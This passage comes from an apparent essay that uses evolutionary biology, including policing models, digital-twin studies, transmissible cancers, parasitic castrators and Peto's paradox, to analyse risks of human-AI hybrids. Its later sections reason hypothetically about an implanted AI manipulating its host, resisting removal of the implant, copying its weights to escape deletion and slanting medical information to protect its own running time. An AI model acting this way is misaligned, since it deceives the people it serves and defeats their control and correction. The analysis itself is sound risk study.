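| Unrelated pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Ten unrelated members | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | below 0.9 |
| Limit for a very large unrelated group | 0 | 1 | 0 | below 1 |

Clones don't compete, and an unrelated pair wastes half of what it could produce. Relatedness would be exactly 0 only in an infinitely large group.

Frank then lets members invest in policing, which protects a fraction of the group's interactions from competition and shares out the proceeds fairly. Suppose that nobody polices, and a rare mutant appears that invests a small amount δ at a cost of cδ. The average level of policing in its group is rδ, and the mutant's success is

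w = (1 − cδ)[1 − (1 − rδ)(1 − r)]

The second bracket simplifies to r[1 + (1 − r)δ]. Everyone else has a success of r, so policing multiplies the mutant's success by 1 + (1 − r)δ and its cost multiplies it by 1 − cδ. When δ is small, the mutant comes out ahead if

r < 1 − c

In Frank's model, policing spreads more easily when relatedness is low, because close relatives already restrain themselves and policing them adds little benefit. Suppose a mutant that polices at full strength gives up a tenth of its own success (c = 0.1). If relatedness, r, is 0.1, the mutant has a success of 0.171, against 0.1 for everyone else. If r is 0.9, the mutant gets 0.891 and the others get 0.9, so policing leaves the mutant slightly worse off.

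Honeybees seem to fit this pattern. A queen mates with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons but only 0.125 to a half-sister's sons, and workers eat one another's eggs. If the queen had mated once, the workers would be full sisters, with a relatedness of 0.375 to one another's sons and less genetic reason to interfere. But relatedness is not the only influence. Atkinson's *Insect policing carries costs* reports that Rob Hammond and Laurent Keller analyzed 50 species of social insects and concluded that what mattered was how much the workers' egg-laying harmed the colony as a whole.

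### What Frank's critics change

Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, dispute the idea that policing is an alternative to relatedness. In their explicit genetic model, with competition held at a fixed level, selection usually favoured policing more strongly in families of full siblings than in families of half-siblings. An individual that polices makes a sacrifice for the group, and sacrifices spread more easily when relatives receive the benefit.

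The relationship reverses when competition can evolve too. Half-siblings compete harder, and the damage increases the need for policing enough to outweigh their weaker relatedness. The model's long-run result matches Frank's. But Brandvain and Wade doubt that many species last long enough to reach it, because the right mutations have to occur in the right order.

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, question Frank's assumption that policing uses up a fraction of whatever the individual has. Under this assumption, policing takes little in absolute terms in a group that selfishness has already ruined. When they removed it, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. A small change to the equation above shows why. If the mutant gives up a fixed amount cδ, its net gain is roughly δ[r(1 − r) − c], and r(1 − r) is small when r is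 near 0 or 1. With c at 0.1, policing spreads only if r is between about 0.11 and 0.89. Close relatives have too little conflict to make policing worthwhile, and members of a large unrelated group get too little of the benefit.

El Mouden and colleagues also found that full policing does not evolve if it cannot repair all the damage that selfishness does. Large groups and competition between relatives make policing less likely. Policing persists more easily than it starts, which suggests a new partnership is in a worse position than an old one.

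Both criticisms weaken the claim that low relatedness favors policing, but neither restores the claim that policing needs high relatedness. In this model, an unrelated pair has r = 0.5, well inside the range where policing can spread. A hybrid is also a pair, but the figure of 0.5 assumes that both partners turn the group's output into offspring, which an AI component does not automatically do.

The lack of policing may also do less damage than Frank's formula implies. *Diminishing returns in social evolution* (Foster, 2004) points out that extra competition often brings smaller and smaller rewards. If a member's share depended on the square root of its effort, for example, competition would settle at (1 − r)/(1 + r). An unrelated pair would then lose a third of its potential output, rather than the half that Frank's formula predicts.

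Relatedness mainly reduces the need for policing. Most cells gain nothing by defecting, so the immune system and other forms of policing are left to deal with the minority that mutate. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004) likewise treat relatedness and policing as two separate limits on selfish reproduction by insect workers. The first premise of the argument about hybrids is therefore too strong about relatedness. A hybrid without relatedness could still police its AI component, but it would have to do so constantly, because the component would have no built-in incentive to cooperate.

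Frank's model also shows a risk of relying on policing alone. Once policing has spread, it evolves towards full strength, and the competitiveness it holds back rises too, towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)]. With r and c both at 0.1, that is 10, compared with 0.9 in a group without policing. Frank compares the members to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until they are brought to the surface. He considers unlimited growth in competitiveness unrealistic, and it stays much lower in a version of the model where competing itself reduces fitness. Still, a member's good behaviour under strict policing is poor evidence that it would behave well without it.

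### Training an AI to share its host's goals

To substitute for genetic relatedness, an engineer would try to give the AI component its host's goals. This would address the problem of rogue goals but do little to stop a harmful version of the AI from spreading, since people might still copy it for reasons unrelated to its goals.

The part of r would go to the weight that the AI component gives to its host's goals. Call this weight g, and let it run from 0 to 1. The remaining weight, 1 − g, goes to anything else the system tends to bring about, such as longer conversations or more sales for its maker. Faced with an action that advances the other end by an amount x and sets the host back by h, the system would act against its host whenever

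(1 − g)x > gh

With g at 0.9, it would do so if the gain were more than nine times the loss. A system 90 per cent loyal by this measure would therefore be reliable when temptations were small but not when one was very large. At g = 1 the problem would disappear, as it does for clones.

A body grows from a single cell, which guarantees that its cells are nearly identical genetically. This keeps r near 1 without any part of the body having to measure it. Training an AI does not guarantee that g will be near 1. Engineers adjust the system until its behaviour looks right on the cases they have tried, and then infer what its goals are. The value of g could also vary with the subject. An assistant might follow its host's wishes closely about music and travel, but hardly at all about whether to cancel the host's subscription to the assistant.

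### How well models reproduce one person

Studies of "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would, give some idea of how much of a person a model can copy. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour. It was 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. It did less well on choices in economic games, where the corresponding figure, based on correlations, was 0.66.

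*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans. Digital twins built from these answers predicted people's responses to held-out questions with about 72 per cent accuracy. When people answered the same questions twice, their own answers were about 82 per cent consistent.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a larger test the same year. It compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2, so the twins captured roughly 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data helped the twins predict how one person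 differed from another, but did little to help them predict anyone's exact answer.

A model can have high accuracy and low correlation because people agree about a great deal. If it predicts the most common answer to each question, it will be right about most individuals even if it has no information specific to them. Similarly, two strangers have almost identical DNA, but their relatedness, r, is about 0 because r counts only the similarity beyond what chance would produce. The correlation of 0.2 is therefore a closer counterpart to r than the accuracy of 72 or 85 per cent.

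A defender of goal copying could reply that the goals most people share matter most. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, keep their savings and not be deceived, so an AI that cared only about what people generally want would already avoid the worst betrayals. This is a reasonable point, and it means that a low correlation does not show that a copy would be dangerous. But the safety would then come from giving the AI decent general values, which a developer could attempt without merging it with anyone.

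These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Most of the twins also worked from a written record of the person, whereas an implant could supply years of continuous data. But prediction is only part of what a substitute for relatedness has to provide, so better prediction would not be enough.

### Why matching answers is weaker than sharing interests

A model can predict what a person wants without tending to bring it about. A good poker player, for example, predicts an opponent's choices to win their money. An AI component that matched its host's answers perfectly might use its knowledge of the host to serve them or to manipulate them, and a test of how well the answers matched would give the same score in either case.

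Copying goals can also fail, because many goals refer to the person who has them. Kant repeats a story in which Francis I of France says that he and his rival, the Emperor Charles V, want the same thing, namely Milan. If a host wants to stay in control of her own life, an AI with a literal copy of that goal would want to stay in control of its own operation. The host needs an AI that wants *her* to stay in control. Genes avoid this problem because a copy in a sister's child counts as much toward the gene's spread as a copy in one's own child.

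The questions in these studies also poorly represent the decisions that put a host at risk. They cover politics, personality, prices and games, and the twin has nothing to gain or lose from its answers. The risk comes from the rare decisions where the host's interests conflict with something else the AI component tends to bring about, such as whether to replace it with a competitor's product. Agreement on a thousand ordinary questions is weak evidence of agreement on those decisions. Similarly, a mutant cell can match its neighbours at almost every gene and still kill the body because of a few differences.

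What people say they want also often conflicts with what they choose. A smoker may say that he wants to quit and then buy cigarettes. A copy trained on what he says would withhold them, while a copy trained on what he does would order more. Neither is clearly a copy of his goals, so someone, probably the company that makes the AI, has to decide which to build.

### A copy of someone who changes

Cells in a body keep nearly the same genes for life, but people's goals change as they have children, lose their faith or fall ill. A copy of a person's goals will therefore become less accurate over time, even if it was perfect at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's goals each year have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the year before, and that changes build up at random. After ten years, the correlation with the original goals would be about 0.6. An unchanged copy of a host's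 goals at 30 could be working against her when she is 50.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the AI component regularly on its host's latest answers and choices. Like the single-cell start, this clears away errors accumulated since the last copy. But it depends on the host's answers still being her own. In the autocomplete experiments, people's opinions moved towards the AI's position even when they accepted none of its suggestions. If this happened in a hybrid, each round of retraining would use views that the AI component had helped to produce. The measured agreement between the two would rise partly because the host had moved towards the AI.

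An engineer could reduce this problem by keeping a record of the host's goals from before the merger, or by asking her about them while the AI was switched off. But relying on an old record would mean treating every later change as an error, including those she made for good reasons. Her answers without the AI would be better evidence, if she could still manage without it and the shifts in her views wore off while it was off.

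## Shared reproductive fate, and tying the AI's survival to its host's

An AI component whose goals differ from its host's might still serve her well if its future depended on hers. Most parts of an organism are in this position, because their genes are passed on only if the body reproduces. Several mechanisms maintain this shared reproductive fate, and biologists have studied what happens when one of them fails.

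### How organisms close private routes

A part's reproductive success depends on how much the whole produces and on the part's share of it. If the part can't change its share, it can gain only by increasing the total. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) ranks preventing parts from leaving more descendants without the whole doing any better as one of the two major forces behind cooperation, along with relatedness.

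Frank's formula for a member's share, relative to the group's average, is

a + (1 − a)z/Z

As before, z is the member's competitiveness and Z the group's average, while a is the fraction of resources that policing protects from competition. When a is 0, a member that competes twice as hard as the average gets twice the average share. When a is 0.9, that member gets only 1.1 times the average share, and when a is 1, competing harder gains it nothing.

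Fair meiosis comes close to a = 1. Each of a parent's two copies of a chromosome has an even chance of being passed on and can't improve it, so each does better only when the organism has more offspring. Frank compares this to the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair rules if they didn't know what position they would hold in society.

He also warns that talk of "interests" can mislead, because fairness cannot evolve merely for the good it will do later. A chromosome that gets into more than half of the sperm often carries harmful genes. A gene elsewhere in the genome that suppresses this chromosome benefits immediately, because it ends up alongside those harmful genes less often.

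Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A mutant cell elsewhere in the body can then multiply but cannot pass its genes to the next generation. The biologist Leo Buss argued in 1987 that this separation of the germline helped animals control competition between their cells. John Maynard Smith replied in 1988 that animals had already solved the problem by starting from a single cell, which keeps relatedness between their cells high. Frank reports some later evidence for Buss's view. Early separation seems to have evolved at about the same time as embryonic cells that can divide indefinitely, which would have made competition more dangerous. He calls this only one opinion about why animals develop as they do.

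Mitochondria have their own DNA, and each cell contains many of them. If they came from both parents, two lineages would compete inside every cell, and the one that copied itself faster could take over even if it supplied energy poorly. In most species they come only from the mother, so those in a cell have nearly the same genome and none gains by out-copying its neighbours. This explanation for one-parent inheritance is widely held, although Ågren and Clark note that some dispute it. Rolf Hoekstra objected in 1987 that a cell that blocks mixing may get no immediate benefit, because its mitochondria would take generations to become less competitive. Blocking would help immediately if mixing also let in parasites, or if mitochondria competed harder whenever they met a different lineage.

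Ordinary cancer shows that closing the long-term routes is not enough. Tumours are common even though a tumour usually dies with its host. Frank's explanation is that competition between cells is much faster than competition between bodies, so a fast-dividing lineage can spread for a while without long-term success. Shared fate removes the lasting reward for going rogue, but a mutant cell still divides because natural selection has no foresight.

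### Mitochondria that pass only through seed

Most flowering plants make both seed and pollen, but their mitochondria usually pass only through seed. A mitochondrial mutation can therefore spread by stopping the plant from making pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* explains that the mutation spreads this way if the plant puts the energy it saves on pollen into making more seed.

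The same change is bad for most of the plant's other genes. Every seed has a mother and a father, so the average plant passes on as many nuclear genes (those on the chromosomes in the cell nucleus) through pollen as through seed. Suppose a rare plant without pollen makes 30 per cent more seed than its neighbours. It passes on 1.3 times as many copies of its mitochondrial genes as they do, but only 0.65 times as many copies of its nuclear genes. It would have to make twice as much seed as its neighbours to pass on as many nuclear genes as they do.

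Nuclear genes called restorers often evolve in response and switch pollen production back on. *Silene, a versatile model system* reviews a group of plants in which some individuals make no pollen. According to the review, wherever plants with and without pollen persist together, restorers must put the plants that carry them at some disadvantage, because otherwise restorers would spread to every plant.

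David and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme mitochondrial DNA divergence underlies genetic conflict over sex determination*, reported the first case of cytoplasmic male sterility in an animal, a freshwater snail. A later experiment, *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Declines in the Presence of Resistant Nuclear Backgrounds* (2025), followed snail populations for 11 generations. The sterilising mitochondria quickly became rarer, with an estimated disadvantage of about 20 per cent, but restorers were already common in these populations at the start.

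In animals, a mitochondrial mutation that harms only males can spread, because a male's mitochondria have no descendants whether he is healthy or not. Ågren and Clark describe a mutation that causes an eye disease mostly in men. The mutation reached Quebec in the 17th century with one of the *Filles du roi*, women whom the French crown sent to the colony, and many of her descendants inherited it.

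A plant's mitochondria depend on it about as completely as any part could. They die when the plant dies, and they need it to make seed. The conflict arises only where what helps the plant reproduce does not help them reproduce.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

The Tasmanian devil's facial cancer is one of the few cancers that spread from one animal to another, so it can survive its host's death. Weinandt, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Atlantic to Pacific*, count one such lineage in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least ten in bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. Each lineage began in a single animal and outlived it.

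The dog tumour spreads when dogs mate, and *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* reports it in at least 90 countries. Estimates of its age range from about 4,000 to 11,000 years. According to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*, it has acquired mitochondria from its hosts at least five times, possibly because a lineage that reproduces asexually accumulates harmful mutations in its mitochondria and eventually needs working replacements.

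These cancers differ greatly in the harm they do. The dog tumour usually regresses after three to nine months, as *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* notes, and has little effect on dog populations. The devils' tumours are usually fatal, and *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression reveals early influence* reports that the devil population fell by 68 per cent over 30 years. A 2020 study concluded that the older of the two devil cancers had settled to a stable level, but Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024), in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, argue that this conclusion rests on faulty data and methods.

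Even a single lineage of the clam cancer affects some populations more than others. On the Atlantic coast of North America, it now infects about 1 to 5 per cent of soft-shell clams, and in about half of those the disease doesn't progress. Weinandt and colleagues found that it had reached Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast. At one site there, 45 per cent of the clams they tested had the cancer in 2022, 32 per cent in 2023 and 81 per cent in 2024. At another, the figure rose from 13 to 37 to 77 per cent over the same years. They found no cancer at three other sites. Atlantic clams have lived with the cancer for decades and seem to have evolved some protection.

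An open route therefore lets a part harm its host without suffering for it, but doesn't make the harm inevitable. The bobtail squid's bacteria also have an open route, but the squid's policing keeps them useful.

### Plasmids, which have one route and still need policing

Plasmids are small pieces of bacterial DNA that copy themselves separately from the chromosome. Some carry useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance, but every copy uses some of the cell's energy. Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, modelled plasmids that cannot move between cells, so they reach new cells only when their host divides.

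These plasmids share their host's fate, yet the ones that copy themselves fastest outnumber the others in the same cell. In the model, each plasmid has three traits that can mutate. The first is its basic copying rate. The second, which the researchers call policing, is how much it makes of an inhibitor that slows the copying of every plasmid in the cell. The third, obedience, is how strongly the plasmid responds to that inhibitor. Neither policing nor obedience has any effect without the other.

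When plasmids had neither policing nor obedience, the copying rate that was best for the cell was just below the rate at which plasmids multiplied out of control and eventually killed it. In simulations that started from this condition, the two traits evolved together. The number of plasmids then returned to a stable level after random changes, and cells divided faster. When the inhibitor took more resources to make, plasmids produced less of it and cells grew more slowly, but obedience did not collapse.

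A plasmid could still cheat by making plenty of inhibitor while responding weakly to it, which would hold back its neighbours more than itself. Restraint evolved in the model despite this because plasmids in the same cell were nearly alike, with roughly ten times as much variation between cells. Cells whose plasmids responded weakly to the inhibitor therefore grew slowly and lost out to cells whose plasmids responded strongly. Kentzoglanakis and colleagues expect restraint to weaken in plasmids that can move to other cells, although they did not simulate this.

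### The routes open to an AI component

An AI component's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers set during training. The maker normally keeps the weights and can run them in many hosts at once, so they remain when a host dies. Even if the host's children inherited her device, the maker would still have its own copy.

The closest biological case to the hybrid's AI is a transmissible cancer, in which one lineage lives in many hosts and outlasts each of them. The comparison is about how the AI spreads, not how harmful it would be. Unlike dogs with a transmissible tumour, people choose their AI products. A maker whose product visibly harmed people would lose customers, so the welfare of hosts would have some influence on which versions spread.

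A simple formula shows how much protection this gives. Let q be the fraction of a version's new copies that depend on its hosts doing well. The remaining fraction, 1 − q, comes from other things, such as advertising, sales bundled with other products, or the difficulty of switching. Suppose that a new feature reduces the first kind of copying by a fraction s and increases the second kind by a fraction k. The feature spreads if

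(1 − q)k > qs

At q = 1 there are no private routes, and a feature that does its hosts any harm in this sense cannot spread. If q is 0.5 and s is 10 per cent, the feature spreads if it increases copying by private routes by more than 10 per cent. If q is 0.2, the increase only has to be more than 2.5 per cent. An implant would probably have a lower q than an app, because a host would need surgery to switch to a competitor's. s includes only harm that changes what hosts do or how long they live, so if hosts don't notice that an assistant is shifting their opinions, as in the autocomplete experiments, s may be close to 0.

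The plasmid model suggests a further problem if a maker installs the same version of its AI in every host. Restraint evolved in the model because cells differed, and those with better-behaved plasmids could outcompete the rest. Identical AIs would remove those differences, so nobody could see that hosts with another version were doing better. Several makers with different products would restore some of the variation, but only if hosts could compare them.

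The copy of an AI that runs inside a host is like a body cell in that it doesn't reproduce. Frank describes insects that pass only some of their symbiotic bacteria to their eggs. The bacteria left behind can gain only by helping the insect, because their relatives in the eggs depend on it. The AI copy's nearest equivalent to those relatives is the weights in the data centre of the company that made it, and they depend on the company. If shared fate favoured loyalty to anyone, it would be to the company more than to the host.

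### Binding the AI to one host

An engineer could try to close these routes by binding the AI component to its host. Three obvious ways are to run it as a single copy locked to the implant, delete it when the host dies, and block all outside updates.

**A single copy.** If the hardware prevented anyone from extracting the weights, nothing the component learned inside its host could spread. A habit of flattering the host, for example, would disappear with the device. But the maker would still have the original version and could install it in other people. Preventing this would require destroying the original or training a separate system for every host, which would be very expensive. A single copy would also have no rivals inside the host, much as one-parent inheritance leaves mitochondria with no rivals in the cell. But nearly identical mitochondria can still stop a plant from producing pollen,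 so a lack of internal competition does not guarantee that a part serves the whole.

Tying the AI's survival to its host's means there can be no backup of the AI, so if the implant failed, the host would lose years of mutual adaptation and perhaps abilities that had come to depend on the implant.

**Deleting the AI component when its host dies** would do little to change which features spread, because the maker would go on copying the weights it holds. The measure is meant to influence a system with goals. An AI component that planned ahead could foresee that it would die with its host, which a tumour cannot do, so shared fate might restrain it better than it restrains cancer.

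Deleting the component when its host dies would give it a reason to protect her only if its goals required that particular copy to keep running. A component that pursued higher sales for its maker could accept its own deletion, since other copies would carry on. A component that did need to keep running would have a reason to protect its host, but also a reason to escape. Its weights would no longer be safe with the maker, so it would gain more by copying itself to another machine. The incentive to escape would grow as the host became old or ill, which is when she would most need to rely on the component. Deletion at death therefore makes the lock against copying more important, and is dangerous if that lock is weak.

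Blocking outside updates would prevent the maker from changing the component's behaviour for its own purposes after installation. An instruction like X's guideline to Grok, which made Grok's claims about abortion lean further, could not reach a component in someone's head overnight.

But the host would lose security fixes as well. If attackers found a flaw in the software, every device of that type would stay vulnerable until a surgeon replaced it. The maker also could not correct a mistake in the component's goals. Retraining on the device could adapt the component to changes in the host, but it could not repair a flaw in the retraining process.

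A compromise would be to accept only updates that the host had approved. Some ants do something similar with the fungus they grow for food. Frank describes an experiment in which researchers gave ants fungus from their own colony or from others. The ants always tended their own fungus but chewed up some of the foreign strains. The ants can evidently detect a foreign strain, whereas most people could not tell from an update's code whether it would harm them. A host would have to rely on a reviewer, so the arrangement would depend on the reviewer's skill and independence from the maker.

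### Keeping a host alive without serving her

Even if all three ties worked and the AI component needed its host to stay alive, it would not need her to live as she wanted. Parasitic castrators similarly need a living host, but they end its reproduction and live off the resources that reproduction would have used.

*Sacculina carcini* is a barnacle that lives in the European shore crab. *Control region sequences indicate that multiple externae represent multiple infections by Sacculina* describes how its roots spread through the crab's body and draw nutrients from its blood. The barnacle's reproductive organs are in a sac under the crab's abdomen, where a female crab would carry her eggs. An infected male's abdomen becomes broad like a female's. In hermit crabs infected by related barnacles, *Morphological feminization in hermit crabs (family Paguridae) induced by rhizocephalan barnacles*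 links this change to males' ability to carry more of the parasite's sacs. The infected crab keeps living and feeding, but its food now supports the barnacle's offspring instead of the crab's own.

Lafferty and Kuris (2009), in *Parasitic castration*, explain castration as a response to a trade-off between how much a parasite takes from its host and how long the host lives. Taking more usually shortens the host's life, and with it the time the parasite has to breed. Reproduction uses a great deal of an animal's energy, but the animal can survive without reproducing. A parasite that castrates its host can therefore take a lot and still have a long-lived host.

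A castrated host may even look healthy if judged by its size or survival. Hall and colleagues (2007) note that some grow unusually large because the parasite diverts resources away from reproduction, probably by interfering with hormones.

A transmissible cancer of mussels may have a similar effect. Burioli, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Traits of a mussel transmissible cancer are reminiscent of a parasitic life*, found that 69 per cent of infected mussels had inactive reproductive organs, compared with about 6 per cent of healthy ones. They examined only 16 infected mussels for this, and they accept that the effect could be a by-product of the disease that doesn't benefit the cancer.

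An AI component with a stake only in its host's survival would have reason to look after her health, but not to care about her friendships, her work or her religion unless they affected how long she lived. It might do better if she stayed at home and saw fewer people, especially people who thought she should have the implant removed.

The AI would also have reason to oppose risks that its host wanted to take. Suppose an operation would end her chronic pain without lengthening her life, but carried a 2 per cent risk of death. She might sensibly accept. If the AI valued only its own running time, the operation would reduce its expected future by 2 per cent and give it nothing in return. If she relied on it for medical information, it could dwell on the risk and say little about the relief. The same conflict would arise if she wanted to climb mountains, join the fire service or refuse treatment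 at the end of her life.

Removing the implant would create the sharpest conflict between the host and the AI component. The component's survival is tied to the host's only through the implant. If she changed her mind about merging and had the implant removed, she could survive, but the component locked to the device could not.

An engineer could instead make the component's survival depend on the host's consent, for example by having it shut down unless she renewed it every month. Her consent would reflect much more of what she cares about than her survival does. But this would also give the component a reason to influence her decision, so she would need to decide with the component switched off, as she would when restating her goals for retraining.

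## Evolutionary time, and testing in its place

Copied goals and shared fate wouldn't fully prevent a hybrid's AI component from going rogue, so the hybrid would also need defences that catch it when it does. Animals have had more than half a billion years to evolve such defences, and a hybrid would start with none.

Time matters because it allows defences to be tested in a long series of organisms, some of which fail. When a young deer dies of a tumour, it does not pass on the genes that left it vulnerable, while deer with slightly better defences go on to breed. Over many generations, this builds up defences that nobody designed. But this process works only if new threats resemble old ones, because selection can favour a defence only against something that is already doing harm.

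Cancer meets this requirement unusually well. Apart from the few transmissible cancers, a tumour dies with its host, along with the mutations that helped it escape, and the next tumour has to start from an ordinary cell. The host's lineage, however, keeps the defences that worked.

### Peto's paradox

Large animals have more cells that could turn cancerous. Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, illustrates the problem with a simple formula. If an animal has n cells and each has a chance p of becoming malignant in a given period, the chance that at least one does is

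1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of causing cancer, an animal with 10,000 cells has a 1 per cent chance of getting it. The chance rises to 63 per cent with a million cells and 95 per cent with three million. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, so at that rate cancer would be almost certain.

A long life should add even more risk. Most cancers need five or six mutations, so they become more common with roughly the sixth power of age. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives an approximate formula from the epidemiologist Richard Peto, in which a species' underlying risk is proportional to

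D × t⁶

Here D is body size and t is maximum lifespan. Doubling the size doubles the risk, but doubling the lifespan multiplies it by 64. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as its relative the rock hyrax and lives about three times as long, so by this formula it should have more than a million times the risk. Yet cancer prevalence is about 4.5 per cent in both.

In 1977, Peto pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but do not get vastly more cancer. The usual explanation of this mismatch, known as Peto's paradox, is that large, long-lived animals have evolved stronger defences. In *The real war on cancer*, Nunney (2012) argues that if more animals die of cancer before they can breed, selection favours better suppression, and the risk of dying young of cancer should end up about the same in large species as in small ones.

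### Whether large animals get more cancer

Two studies published early in 2025 found that larger species do get more cancer. The first, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), by Zachary Compton and others, used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species in zoos and similar institutions. Malignant tumours were more common in heavier species, but this showed only after the researchers adjusted for length of pregnancy, because species with long pregnancies get less cancer. In a preprint of the study, Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023) put the unadjusted increase at 0.65 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weight, which was not statistically significant. Species also differed for reasons other than size. Benign or malignant tumours turned up in 63 per cent of ferrets but in fewer than 1.3 per cent of common porpoises.

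In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 263 species from cancer data that Compton's team had published, modelling the number of tumours in each species instead of the percentage of animals affected. They found that malignancy increased with body size in mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, and concluded that the paradox is false. But the increase was modest. As Simons reads their results, malignancy rises from about 2.5 per cent to about 7 per cent over a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass.

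In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied that Peto never claimed that cancer does not increase with body size. He was puzzled that the increase is so much smaller than expected from the number of cells. Simons makes the same objection, and Butler and colleagues accept that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they became larger. The two sides disagree about what counts as the paradox, but both think that large animals have much less cancer than they would with a mouse's defences.

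They also disagree about how quickly the defences evolve. Butler and colleagues found less cancer, for a given size, in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size rapidly. In the Asian elephant, this effect reduced predicted malignancy by 56 per cent, to the level expected in an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. Compton, Boddy and colleagues (*Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, 2026) call the statistical model "deeply flawed" and found no such effect when they reanalysed the data. They expect a lineage that has recently evolved a larger body to remain vulnerable until selection improves its defences.

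The data may be too sparse to settle this. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed several datasets and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer, though the size of both effects is very uncertain. With fewer than 25 post-mortem records for a species, it is hard to tell whether a tenth of its members get cancer or almost none do.

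### The elephant's extra genes

Elephants' extra copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells destroy themselves, show how slowly a defence can build up. In *TP53 copy number expansion*, Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016) counted the original gene and 19 extra copies in the African elephant, at least some of them active. They estimate that the first extra copy arose about 64 million years ago. No more became established for about 25 million years, then the number grew quickly as the elephant's ancestors became larger. The American mastodon, whose lineage split from the elephant's about 25 million years ago, had only three to eight extra copies. Cells from other species reacted more strongly to DNA damage when they were given elephant copies.

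It is less certain how much cancer these genes prevent. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* cites a study that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants. But even if 8 per cent of elephants had such tumours, about one in twenty samples of 35 would contain none. The paper also notes that the gene copies may have accumulated by chance. When Compton and colleagues damaged the DNA of cells from 15 species, the strength of the cells' response did not significantly predict how often a species got tumours.

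### Why the defences still fail

After all this time, cancer is still common in people. The World Health Organization's cancer agency estimated from 2022 data that about one in five people develop it during their lives, and about one in nine men and one in twelve women die of it. In the United States, about two in five people receive a diagnosis. *Chromosome‐level Asian elephant genome assembly and comparative genomics of long‐lived mammals* cites an older estimate that cancer kills 4.81 per cent of elephants, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people.

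One reason some cancer remains is that stronger defences against it also do harm. Da Silva (2026) notes in *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* that mice with unusually active TP53 resist cancer better but are smaller, die younger and are less fertile. Selection favours a stronger defence only while it increases the number of offspring overall.

The other reason is age. A gene that kills its carrier reduces only the offspring that the carrier has yet to produce. Da Silva's figures for giant dog breeds, which cover breeding between the ages of two and six, show how quickly this effect declines. A dog can expect 36.8 offspring in that period. A cancer that killed every dog after it bred at two but before it bred at three would remove 77 per cent of those offspring. A cancer that struck between five and six would remove 14 per cent, and a later one would remove none. Most human cancers appear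 after people have had their children, so selection against them is weak.

In dogs, too, the threat may have grown faster than the defence. Breeders established most European breeds within the past 200 years, and some became very large. In modern breeds, cancer's share of deaths rises from 17 per cent in dogs weighing 10 kilograms to 29 per cent in those weighing 50. Da Silva suggests that the large breeds' defences against cancer have not yet caught up with their size. Breeds more than 500 years old live 1.3 years longer than modern breeds of the same weight, which fits this explanation, but he had cancer figures for only three of the older breeds. Nunney argues instead that breeders select dogs too young for most cancers to matter. Da Silva replies that cancer already causes about a third of deaths at age six.

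### Suppressors that spread within years

Policing can also evolve much faster than this. The butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* often carries *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that passes from mothers to their offspring. Males don't pass it on, and some strains kill male embryos. *Sex determination systems as the interface between male-killing bacteria and their hosts* reports that 99 per cent of females in Samoa carried such a strain in 2001, and there was one male for every 100 females. Males were much more common by 2005 because a suppressor of male-killing was spreading, and by 2006 there were nearly as many males as females. The change took fewer than ten generations.

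Hornett, Charlat and colleagues (2006), in *Evolution of Male-Killer Suppression in a Natural Population*, had found complete suppression in the same butterfly in Southeast Asia, and their simulations showed that suppressors can spread very rapidly. The speed varies, though, and *Fifty-Year Trend Towards Suppression of Wolbachia-Induced Male-Killing by Its Butterfly Host* describes a shift in this species that took decades.

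A suppressor can take much longer to appear than to spread. The Samoan population had been short of males for more than a century, or about 400 butterfly generations. Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues (2019) report in *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* that male-killing went on for 800 to 1,000 generations across several populations before suppression evolved. They tested whether the wait was long because suppression needed mutations in several genes, but traced suppression to a single region of the genome.

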